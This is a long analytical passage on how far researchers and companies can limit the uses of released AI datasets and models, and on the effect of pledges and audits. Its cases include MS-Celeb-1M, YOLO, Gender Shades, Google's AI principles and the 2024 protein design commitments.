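Authors can take down work they no longer want people to use. Two datasets show how much control authors keep over work they have released. Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, with more than 10 million pictures of roughly 100,000 people, for research on face recognition. Researchers at Duke University released DukeMTMC, video footage of people walking on campus, for research on tracking people from one camera to another.

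Academics, security contractors and military researchers around the world downloaded the footage from Duke, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019). *Duke MTMC*, an investigation published on Exposing.ai, reviewed more than 100 papers that used the footage. Some of these papers had links to the Chinese military, or to companies that supplied technology for the surveillance of Uighur Muslims. Patents that cite vision research are also evidence of such use.

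DukeMTMC's licence banned commercial use. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) point out in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that this would not have stopped a government. Police or military surveillance is not commercial, but it may be the use that the people in the footage would object to most.

Both datasets went offline in April 2019, after investigators and the press had drawn attention to them. To find out whether researchers kept using them, Peng and colleagues listed datasets and models derived from the two, collected the papers that cited any of these or the originals, and read a sample of about 20%. In the sampled papers from 2020, researchers had used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Multiplying by five to cover all the papers gives roughly 270 and 370 uses that year. The true numbers were probably higher, because Peng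 and colleagues kept finding derivatives that were not on their list.

Copies explain much of the continued use of withdrawn datasets. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two public archives. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, so the withdrawal worked for the original, but two derived datasets containing its images remained online. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had earlier found 135 papers that used the Duke data in some form, at least 116 of which relied on derived datasets. Many of these researchers could have continued without noticing that the original was gone.

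The 2020 counts show that withdrawing the datasets did not end their use, but not how much it reduced that use, because we cannot know how many papers would have used the datasets if they had stayed online. Some of the papers will have come from projects that started before April 2019, and others used the data to study the problem itself. For example, *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, published in 2020, used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that a group at Imperial College London had offered for a competition, and was meant to inform the debate about how researchers collect such data.

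The creators also failed to make clear that researchers should stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gives other researchers no reason to stop using a copy. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with people, but the apology did not appear on the dataset's page, which stopped working. A clear public statement would have given conferences grounds to reject papers that used the data, or to press authors to replace it, as NeurIPS ethics reviewers did with another withdrawn dataset.

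Taking down the MS-Celeb-1M website also removed the only official copy of the dataset's licence. The licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistributing the dataset or anything derived from it. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on the images. Only three kept the non-commercial condition, and the other 18 had licences that permit commercial use.

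Peng and colleagues found 14 online posts in which programmers asked whether they could legally use models trained on non-commercial data. One person replied that nearly everyone assumes the restrictions do not apply to such models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building AI, cited legal guidance that commercial use might be acceptable but said there was no answer they could publish. The programmers who asked had read the conditions but lacked a clear answer, which the dataset's creators could have given by stating whether the licence also covered trained models.

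### Withdrawing a voice model

Microsoft withdrew a model much faster in 2025. On 25 August it released VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of realistic speech with as many as four speakers. Microsoft said the model was intended for research and development, and warned that people could use synthetic speech for impersonation and fraud. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that it had found uses "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code.

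In an earlier notice, which survives in a copy of the project, Microsoft (2025) went further and said it had disabled the project until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". No company could meet that standard after publishing a model, because it cannot delete other people's copies. One person who posted a copy of *VibeVoice* on Hugging Face had made it from another user's earlier re-upload, and thanked that user for it.

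The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft removed the code but kept a smaller version of the speech model available, and in 2026 its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still listed that version, with about 35,000 downloads. The company may have considered the smaller version less dangerous, but it did not say so in its notice. Microsoft did act on its stated principle of responsible use, though the withdrawal probably could not have stopped anyone who already had the code.

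Microsoft was more careful with its next release, a smaller speech model for real-time use published in December 2025. The model came with a limited set of voices in a format meant to make deepfakes harder to create, and users who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team. This restriction is more promising than the original notice because it is built into the download, though a skilled programmer might still find a way around it.

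David Gray Widder and colleagues (2022) interviewed people who worked on an open-source project for making deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). According to the summary in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), the developers recognised the ethical problems but saw that strict rules could lead people to copy the project and continue it without those rules. They struggled to reconcile their ethical duties with the open-source principle that anyone may use and change the software.

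This limits what such a project can enforce. Its leaders can refuse to add a feature or help a user who wants to make pornography, but if they are too strict, that user can switch to a copy whose leaders do not object. The original project would then have a cleaner record without preventing any harm. However, somebody has to maintain the copy, and many users will not bother to switch, so even a rule that people can evade may prevent some casual misuse.

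### Limiting access from the start

A developer can instead withhold the full model. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let researchers send it requests over the internet, as Contractor and colleagues describe. This arrangement lets a company watch for misuse and close an account, which is much quicker than suing over a licence.

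Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights is not a perfect defence. Henderson and Lemley point out that monitoring can expose users' confidential information, and that outsiders can imitate a model without seeing its weights. Researchers at Stanford used answers from ChatGPT to train a much smaller model, Alpaca, which produced similar text. Most university teams also cannot afford to run servers for other people.

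A less demanding option is *gated release*, in which authors send the files only to people they have approved. The researchers who gave their face-recognition model to thirty university groups used this method. Suppose each group had a 1% chance of leaking the model, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaked it would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. With 300 groups, it would be about 5%. Gated release can therefore protect a model that a few specialists need, but it is likely to fail for one that is widely useful. After a single leak, the authors are in the same position as Microsoft with VibeVoice.

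Requiring approval to use a model also hinders people who would never misuse it. Other researchers need access to check a result, look for bias or build on the work, and those without a well-known university behind them may find it hardest to get approval. Few could afford to train a replacement. Contractor and colleagues cite reports that GPT-3 cost over $10 million to train.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021) weighs these drawbacks for LAION-400M, a huge public collection of images and captions. Its authors found serious problems in the data, including pornography and malignant stereotypes, but opposed withdrawing it because researchers have so little access to collections of this size. Private companies could have kept using similar data that outsiders could not inspect. The authors preferred a stricter licence to discourage use outside research. Evidence on licences suggests many users would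 have ignored it, but withdrawing the dataset would have most hurt the researchers most willing to respect the licence.

For most academic authors, the practical choice is between releasing work under a licence and gating access to it. McDuff and colleagues note that teams without lawyers have often had to release their work with no restrictions or not release it at all. A standard licence gives them an option in between, which is reasonable when misuse would be annoying but not disastrous. If a single misuse could do great harm, gating makes more sense, because authors can open access later but cannot take back a public release. Even then, keeping a model private achieves little if a rival publishes a similar one, which is one reason some researchers have proposed field-wide agreements on release.

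## What companies and public agencies take from research papers

A company that wants to recognise faces in poor light may not need the model that researchers built. It can read their paper and build its own version, hire one of them, learn about their work at a conference it sponsors, or copy their code. What happens to the researchers' stated wishes depends on which of these it does.

| Route | What the company gets | What happens to the authors' conditions |
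|---|---|---|
| Reading and citing the paper | The idea | They do not bind the company, because copyright covers text and code but not methods |
| Hiring an author | Know-how | The author can object from inside, but the employer decides |
| Sponsoring a conference | Early contact with researchers and results | Sponsors deal with the organisers, so authors set no terms |
| Copying code or a model | A working program | The licence may apply, but programmers often drop it |

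Authors could also patent the method and refuse to license it for surveillance. But patents are expensive, and in much of the world they would have to apply for one before publishing the paper.

### Patents that cite vision research

Patents are one of the few public records of the first route because they cite earlier work, including research papers. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) linked more than 19,000 papers to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The papers appeared between 1990 and 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's leading meeting. *Nature* published the study in 2025 with the same main figures, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025).

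The researchers closely read 100 of the papers and 100 patents that cited them, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans. The table lists each document under its most specific target.

| Target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
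| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Not specified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The 90% comes from a sample of papers that had already been cited in patents, so it does not describe computer vision as a whole. "Data about humans" is also a broad category. It includes a method for recognising office furniture, and would include a car that brakes for pedestrians as well as a camera that follows shoppers. Kalluri and colleagues defend the breadth by citing surveillance scholarship, which holds that the mere possibility of being watched makes people afraid and leads them to censor themselves. In its own study of vision papers, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted only algorithms that could be used to watch individuals or groups, such as face recognition, and noted that many of their uses are benign.

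Kalluri and colleagues also looked for features that would hinder surveillance, such as a guarantee that people keep control of data about them. None of the 200 documents offered that guarantee. This may be the study's most telling result about commitments, because researchers who want to limit the use of a method can build the limit into it, and hardly any in this sample did.

The researchers used software to classify the full set of patents, labelling a patent as surveillance if it contained any of 57 words or phrases. The number of papers with at least one surveillance patent rose more than fivefold, from about 330 in the 1990s (50% of the 664 papers with patents) to about 1,840 in the 2010s (79% of 2,327). Most of the increase came from growth in the number of papers with any patent, which rose 3.5-fold.

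The word list includes "hand", "office", "purchase" and "street", so a patent could qualify with the phrase "on the other hand". Kalluri and colleagues checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable ones, such as "store", but ten is a small sample. A paper counted if just one of its patents contained a listed word, and about 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, roughly half, contained one. If each patent had an independent 50% chance of containing one, a paper with *k* patents would qualify with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 50% for one patent, 75% for two and 88% for three. Part of the rise from 50% to 79% could therefore be due to papers attracting more patents each. However, the citation database misses about a fifth of the links between patents and papers, which makes the count too low.

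Even a perfect count of the research papers cited in patents would not show what companies deployed. Companies never build some of the inventions they patent, and they also use some methods without patenting them. They may also cite a paper only to explain how their own invention differs from it.

Authors who do not acknowledge that their method detects people are unlikely to say which people it should not be used on. Kalluri and colleagues found that many papers call people "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but its first figure includes labels such as "person sitting" in tiny type. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, told 404 Media in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences.

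### How to test whether commitments make a difference

Kalluri and colleagues did not compare papers with and without ethical commitments, so their study doesn't show whether commitments work. Someone could make that comparison with similar data. Kalluri's team estimates that a patent typically appears three to four years after the paper it cites, so papers from 2020 to 2022 are now old enough to include.

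A researcher could pair each computer vision paper that rules out use in surveillance with one that does not, matching them on conference, year, subfield, approximate number of citations and policy on releasing code. Readers who did not know which papers had commitments would judge whether the patents citing each paper described identifying or tracking people. If 79% of the papers without commitments were cited by such patents, and commitments lowered this to 69%, the study would need about 300 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a five-point drop would take about 1,100 in each group, and there may not be that many papers with explicit commitments on surveillance.

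Matching would not remove every difference between authors. One partial remedy is to follow the same authors over time and see whether the patents citing their work change after they start attaching conditions. Another is to compare NeurIPS, which began requiring impact statements in 2020, with CVPR, which did not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of vision papers leading to surveillance patents fell by six points at NeurIPS between 2019 and 2020 but by one point at CVPR. The requirement might explain the five-point difference. But most of the 2020 statements contained no commitment, so this comparison would mainly test the effect of writing about harm.

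### Who sponsors the conferences

Companies also get access to research by sponsoring the conferences where researchers present it. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, listed 469 technology companies and research institutes that had sponsored at least one of the three main computer vision conferences, including CVPR, between 2004 and 2024. They searched the sponsors' websites, the wider web and six public databases for evidence of military or surveillance work. They found it for 44% of the sponsors, of which 136 had military ties and another 70 had only surveillance ties. Roughly a third of these sponsors did not advertise the connection.

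Sponsors can show their products and recruit at the conference. At the 2020 European conference, sponsorship cost between £5,000 and £17,500, a modest price for a technology company.

The 44% is a share of sponsors, and does not show how much of the money or research served military purposes. A weapons manufacturer counts the same as a software company with one defence contract. Garcia and Katirai give no figure for technology companies that do not sponsor conferences, so it is unclear whether sponsors are unusual. At CVPR between 2009 and 2011, more than 78% of a much smaller group of sponsors had military ties, so the field has not simply become more military. Sponsors with surveillance ties were rare until about 2014, when face recognition had begun to work well.

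Garcia and Katirai describe a case that shows how a company can benefit from research with good aims. In 2020, a workshop at the European Conference on Computer Vision ran a contest to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. The contest drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company, helped label the images and provided €2,000 in prizes. Garcia and Katirai report that the company's main clients include the Israeli authorities, who use its systems to monitor Palestinians.

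Many of the entrants presumably wanted to protect people with darker skin from errors, but a system that makes fewer errors on these people is also better at tracking them. Garcia and Katirai do not show that AnyVision used any of the entries, and a less biased system could also lead to fewer wrongful arrests. Still, if an author asks only for fairness and not for limits on surveillance, a company can fully meet the request while doing what the author would most object to.

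### What happened after Joseph Redmon quit

Joseph Redmon helped create YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds objects in an image and draws a labeled box around each one. Redmon and Farhadi's 2018 paper *YOLOv3* presented a version that took 22 milliseconds per image, or about 45 images a second, which is fast enough for live video.

"YOLOv3: An Incremental Improvement" ends by asking what people will do with object detectors. It includes dark jokes about companies that harvest personal data and about the military, and a footnote discloses funding from Google and the US Office of Naval Research. The paper states the principle that researchers have "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing", but it set no conditions on who could use YOLO, and the code was online for anyone to download.

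Redmon went further in February 2020, announcing on Twitter that he had stopped research on computer vision because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reproduces the post. The post came up in a discussion of the new NeurIPS impact statements, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). Some researchers replied that the field needed people with these worries.

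In April 2020 another team released *YOLOv4*, which was 10% more accurate and 12% faster than Redmon's last version. Its creators wanted people to train it on one ordinary graphics card and hoped for "mass usage at an affordable price". The company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 the same year and has published new versions since. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) credits the company's tools with spreading YOLO much more widely in research and industry.

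Developers used YOLO because it was fast, well documented and open source, according to the newsletter Import AI (2020). The same qualities let others continue developing it without its creator, Redmon. Redmon's departure probably had little effect on the supply of detectors, although nobody can know what the next version would have been like if Redmon had stayed. The two-month gap between the announcement and YOLOv4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Import AI dates the departure to 2019 and the new team must have started work before April.

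Some of the later work is explicitly military. In *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV*, Solovei (2025) trained an Ultralytics model to spot tanks and armoured vehicles from a drone. *Exploring Neural Network Methods for Software of Military Object Detection*, by Bychkov, Merkulova and colleagues, compares YOLO with two other detectors for a similar task. Both are Ukrainian university projects, and neither is evidence of a deployed weapon. The researchers might see detecting tanks as defence against an invasion, and Solovei added pictures of civilians and their vehicles to the training data to address ethical concerns. Redmon objected to military applications in general, but later users of the code apply their own ethics.

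Redmon never promised to stay out of the field, and has since returned to it. He and Farhadi are both co-authors of *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model that analyses satellite images. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the model for non-profit and humanitarian groups, which use it for work such as protecting mangroves. Ai2 released it under its own licence, with guidelines for responsible use. Jimmy Guerrero of Voxel51, a company whose software works with the model, writes that the licence bars military use and use by extractive industries.

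The licence is much closer to a commitment than the last page of the YOLOv3 paper, though the data may protect privacy better than the licence does. Each pixel covers ten metres on the ground, so a person is far too small to see, let alone recognise. Herzog and colleagues do not present the resolution as an ethical choice, and the images can still be useful to an army.

### An audit that changed products

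In at least one case, companies changed their products after researchers criticised them in a paper. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled them by gender and skin type. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

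Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They added Amazon and Kairos to the test and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
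| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The two added companies make this one of the best available approximations to the difference test. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too, but their error rates in 2018 were close to those of the other three before the audit. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, and they may have started from an even worse position. The audited companies may also have already been making improvements. But it would be quite a coincidence if all three happened to fix the problem Buolamwini and Gebru had just publicised, while the other two had not.

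The audit tested only whether software could guess gender. Garcia and Katirai cite it for the claim that facial recognition is less accurate for people who are not white, but identifying a person takes different software. Amazon objected on similar grounds to the follow-up, saying the results did not reflect how its customers used the product. The companies could also have tuned their software to do well on this kind of photograph without improving it as much on blurred images from a street camera.

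### A pledge that large companies did not sign

In December 2018 the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school launched the Safe Face Pledge. It asked companies that sold facial analysis to respect human life and rights, address bias, be open about how customers used their products, and write these duties into their contracts. Some of the commitments were general principles, but others, such as refusing to contribute to lethal uses, were specific enough to check. Three small organisations, Robbie.AI, Simprints and Yoti, signed at the launch, but Amazon, IBM and Microsoft did not.

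The same researcher was involved in both efforts, in the same industry and the same year, but the demands on companies differed. A company had to collect more varied photographs and retrain its software to do better in the audit, which also improved its product, while it might have had to turn away customers to honour the pledge.

The cost-benefit model of broken promises also applies here. In the audit, a company was almost certain to get caught, because outsiders could rerun the test without its consent. The results named each company beside its competitors, so a bad score could cost it sales. With the pledge, a company could avoid any risk of breaking it by not signing. Outsiders would also have struggled to catch a signer breaking it, because contracts with police forces and armies are often confidential.

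Redmon's departure put even less pressure on companies. It did not require them to answer a question, publish a score or refuse a customer, and they already had the code.

The audit's success shows that researchers can get companies to fix a measurable fault that embarrasses them and that they would benefit from fixing. It is much weaker evidence that companies will give up a profitable use because researchers object, which is the aim of most commitments on surveillance.

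### Limits on sales to the police

Three companies gave up some sales of facial recognition in June 2020. Within four days, IBM announced it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police until a national law governed the technology.

The audits probably contributed, since they had given campaigners and politicians clear evidence of bias. But the audits had been public for more than a year, and the companies acted only during the mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The timing suggests the protests mattered more, though without the research the protesters would have had a weaker case against this particular technology.

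The limits have lasted in different forms:

| Company | What it did later |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | Retired the features that guess gender, age and emotion in 2022, and in May 2024 barred US police from using another of its AI services for facial recognition |
| IBM | Won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching |

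Each company's limit on facial recognition was narrower than many people assumed. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon replied that its pause applied only to comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that nothing suggested a breach. IBM had promised to stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition, and argued that the British system was not general-purpose. Microsoft's original promise applied to police only in the United States. Police could also buy from specialist firms such as Clearview AI, which had made no such promise.

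An audit by Buolamwini and Gebru showed that Microsoft's software was poor at classifying the gender of some women. Microsoft first made the software more accurate. Four years later, in 2022, it withdrew the feature from general use, which was more than Buolamwini and Gebru had asked for.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

Companies depend on their staff, so hiring gives researchers a kind of influence that a published paper does not. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to detect objects in drone footage. By early April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a protest letter. They warned that the work could damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", according to Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. On 1 June the news site Gizmodo reported that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019.

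In June 2018, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons as well as surveillance that violated international norms. The list left room for interpretation. It covered technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, and a company could argue that software for analysing drone footage had a different purpose. Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

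The principles cannot have caused the decision on Maven, because the decision came first. Staff pressure seems to have produced both. The principles may have had some effect later that year, when Google declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Either reason might have been enough. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

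In February 2025, Google removed the list. In its new principles, it promised human oversight and respect for international law but no longer ruled out weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

A company that withdraws a promise before acting against it has not broken the promise, but a researcher who joined Google in 2019 because of the list would still have to resign or start another protest. The commitment had no end date and no penalty for dropping it, so when defence work became more attractive and staff pressure weakened, Google could remove it by editing a web page.

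### What a company's vocabulary can show

Companies can also change their ethical language more gradually. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched material OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025 for "ethics" and related words. At least one of these words appeared in 16 of 424 articles on the company's website (3.8%) and in 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%). In 2024, the website articles mentioned ethics seven times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. The article that used ethics words most was about a new compliance officer, and used them only to describe the officer's previous job at Uber.

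OpenAI and outside co-authors wrote two of the three publications that used ethics words most heavily: a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI and a 2020 report on how to make claims about AI more trustworthy. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic partners give the company more reason to discuss ethics explicitly. That is plausible, but three documents are too few to show it. Both reports were about policy, so they might have used the same words without outside co-authors.

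The gap between 3.8% and 17.2% is also hard to interpret. Research papers are usually much longer than web articles, so they are more likely to contain any given word. The mentions may also be incidental. In 24 of the 30 publications the researchers examined closely, ethics words appeared three times or fewer, often in the name of a dataset or in an example of forbidden content.

Counting words cannot establish Wilfley and colleagues' conclusion that OpenAI engages in "ethics washing", using ethical language for its reputation without accepting real limits. The company could protect people's privacy under the heading of safety, or mention ethics on every page and ignore it. When Google dropped the ban on weapons from its principles, it presented the new version in a post titled "Responsible AI". Finding out whether a company keeps its commitments requires listing them and checking each one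 over time. The researchers are more convincing when they warn that "safety" tends to direct attention to technical risks and away from questions such as who loses their job.

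## Pledges signed by many researchers in a field

A research group that refuses to sell its face-recognition model to the police loses the fee, and the police can buy a similar model elsewhere. If every group able to build one refused, the police would have nobody to buy from, and no group would lose business to a less scrupulous rival. Researchers therefore sometimes make commitments jointly. A joint pledge usually has no more legal force than a single author's promise, so its organisers have to create a *norm*, a rule that people in a group follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who breaks it.

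### Beliefs and expectations

People can believe that a rule is right without expecting anyone to follow it. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argued that a norm depends on people expecting enough others to follow the rule, and expecting enough others to think that they should follow it too. Someone with a strong conviction might follow the rule even if nobody else did, but few people are that firm when following it would mean losing money or a publication.

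Suppose everyone who runs a laboratory in some field privately thinks researchers should test a model for dangerous uses before releasing it, but assumes that colleagues would find this fussy. Nobody tests, and each takes the others' inaction as proof that they don't care. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller described an example at Princeton University, where students were on average less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the typical student was. In such a field, a pledge signed by many researchers could change practice without changing anyone's opinion, because the signers would learn that they already agreed.

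A signature is better evidence of opinion than of conduct. A pledge with 100 names shows that 100 people will endorse a rule in public, but not whether they will follow it when a deadline is near. The names are more convincing if the signers had to give something up, or if someone will check whether they comply.

### A hundred laboratories

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how behaviour can spread through a group. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model works just as well for laboratories.

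Suppose 100 laboratories are deciding whether to buy DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. Each has a threshold, the number of other laboratories that must adopt the rule before it will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one laboratory at each. The laboratory with a threshold of 0 adopts the rule first, which is enough for the laboratory with a threshold of 1. Two adopters are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 adopt the rule.

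Suppose the laboratory that would join after one other now waits for two. The first laboratory still joins, but none is willing to be second, so no more join. The other 99 laboratories are as willing as before, and the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A visitor would see almost every laboratory ignoring the rule and might conclude that almost all of them opposed it.

| Thresholds | Laboratories that join |
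|---|---|
| One laboratory at each number from 0 to 99 | 100 |
| The same, but the laboratory at 1 now needs 2 | 1 |
| The same as the first row, but the laboratory at 40 now needs 41 | 40 |
| The same as the second row, but a funder persuades one of the two laboratories at 2 to join early | 100 |

In general, let *F*(*n*) be the number of laboratories with a threshold of *n* or less. If *n* laboratories follow the rule now, *F*(*n*) laboratories will follow it in the next round, and the spread stops when *F*(*n*) = *n*. With one laboratory at each number, *F*(*n*) is *n* + 1 until everyone has joined. In the second row of the table, *F*(1) = 1, so the spread stops at one laboratory.

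Organisers can keep a pledge from stalling early by collecting signatures privately and publishing them all at once. If 90 laboratories appear on the list on the first day, it doesn't matter whether a public list would have stalled at 1 or 40 signatures. They can also tell each laboratory that its signature will count only if enough others sign.

The process can also run in reverse. Suppose all 100 laboratories have joined and the one with a threshold of 50 leaves for good. The most hesitant laboratory, which needs 99 others, now sees only 98 and leaves as well. The next most hesitant is then one short, and the departures continue until only 50 remain. One public breach can therefore do much more damage than its direct effect, at least when many members were barely willing to join.

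Real laboratories do not give all their colleagues equal weight, and one may care only about its closest competitor. Others may have no threshold, because they would gain most by breaking the rule while everyone else kept it. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each laboratory does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone kept it. Solving this problem requires changing the incentives, for example by penalising breaches, rather than adding signatures.

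### The commitments on protein design

Researchers now use AI to design new proteins for vaccines, medicines and industrial processes, but someone might use the same methods to design a toxin. To make a designed protein, a laboratory usually orders from a specialist company the DNA that encodes it. The company can screen the order by comparing it with sequences known to be dangerous.

In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on these risks with academics, companies, funders and government officials. In *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, the institute announced that it would help to develop voluntary guidelines. A panel that included Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, prepared the text, which was published on 8 March 2024 as *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development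 of AI*.

The signatories made ten commitments. The easiest to check is the commitment to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that show that they follow industry-standard screening practices. Signatories also agreed to evaluate the risks of their software, report concerning research practices, and review the field's risks at regular, secure meetings. The promise to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm" is closer to a principle than a rule, because researchers can disagree about how likely overall harm is.

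Even the specific commitments let signatories act "in ways that are appropriate for them." The pledge lists ways to carry out each one, such as limiting the release of software with unresolvable risks, but a researcher who releases a risky model after a brief evaluation could still claim to have complied.

The New York Times reported more than 90 signatures when the organisers published the statement, and UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) counted more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries. About a week later, *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools*, from Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develop protein software, gave a figure of 154. That count may be too high, because it named Yann LeCun and Raj Panjabi among the signers, and both appear on a separate list of supporters who made no commitments.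 According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, more than 170 leaders of research teams signed in 2024. By 24 April 2025 the list had 186 names.

Most of the signatures therefore came at the launch or soon after, as one would expect if the organisers recruited people they knew and then published the names together. This timing is not good evidence that one signature led to another, since many of the later signers may just have taken longer to hear about the statement.

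GeekWire (2024) reported that researchers at Google DeepMind were not among the early signers. Their absence was conspicuous because DeepMind had used its AlphaFold program to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins. A spokesperson pointed to Google's AI principles and to the outside experts the company had consulted before releasing AlphaFold. Two DeepMind researchers, Lucy Colwell and Vinicius Zambaldi, had signed by April 2025. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the institute's director, David Baker, had not. Signatories signed as individuals, so Colwell's and Zambaldi's signatures did not commit DeepMind.

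### What the protein pledge changed

The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the commitments, and nobody appears to have published a check on whether signatories kept them. The commitment on DNA purchases would be fairly simple to check. An auditor could ask all 186 signatories which companies they had bought DNA from since signing, then find out whether those companies screened their orders.

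A good audit result would still be weak evidence that the pledge had an effect. Large DNA suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common way to screen orders. Many signatories probably used these suppliers before 2024 and could keep the pledge by continuing to do so. To measure the pledge's effect, the auditor would also need purchase records from before March 2024, and from similar laboratories whose leaders did not sign.

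Days after the Seattle summit, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that called for stronger standards for DNA screening. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. An American signatory who switched suppliers during that period might have done so to keep a grant rather than to honor the pledge.

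Other work that fits the commitments also started before the pledge. In 2023, Microsoft began studying whether AI could help people evade screening, in a project led by two of its researchers, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, who both later signed the pledge. Their team used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer, so that the DNA looked different but the protein might still work. Screening software missed many of the new versions. The researchers then worked with the software's developers on updates, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

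Similarly, the team behind Evo, an AI model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data as a safety measure. Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who led that work, signed the pledge, but they had described this precaution in a draft paper about ten days before the pledge came out.

The meetings are easier to connect to the pledge. In its reply to a US government request for information, Rosetta Commons (2025) described a roundtable on biosecurity in August 2024, a workshop in Copenhagen that November and a survey. In January 2025, scientists and policy specialists met in Washington for the Responsible Biodesign Workshop. The workshop opened with a presentation of the community statement, and one of its four sessions covered how to carry out the commitments (Rosetta Commons, *Bridging Science and Policy*, 2025).

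*Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants recommended screening that could cope with AI-designed sequences, better assessments of the risks and benefits of design tools, and regular contact between scientists and policymakers. The pledge probably helped to bring these people together and gave them a text to work from. Biosecurity groups might have held a similar meeting without it, since several of them had come to the 2023 summit. Somebody still had to carry out the workshop's recommendations.

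### The pause on recombinant DNA

Haydon told GeekWire that the "explicit model" for the protein summit was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on how to handle recombinant DNA safely. Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. By 1974 a few laboratories could insert such DNA into bacteria, and some biologists feared the bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes.

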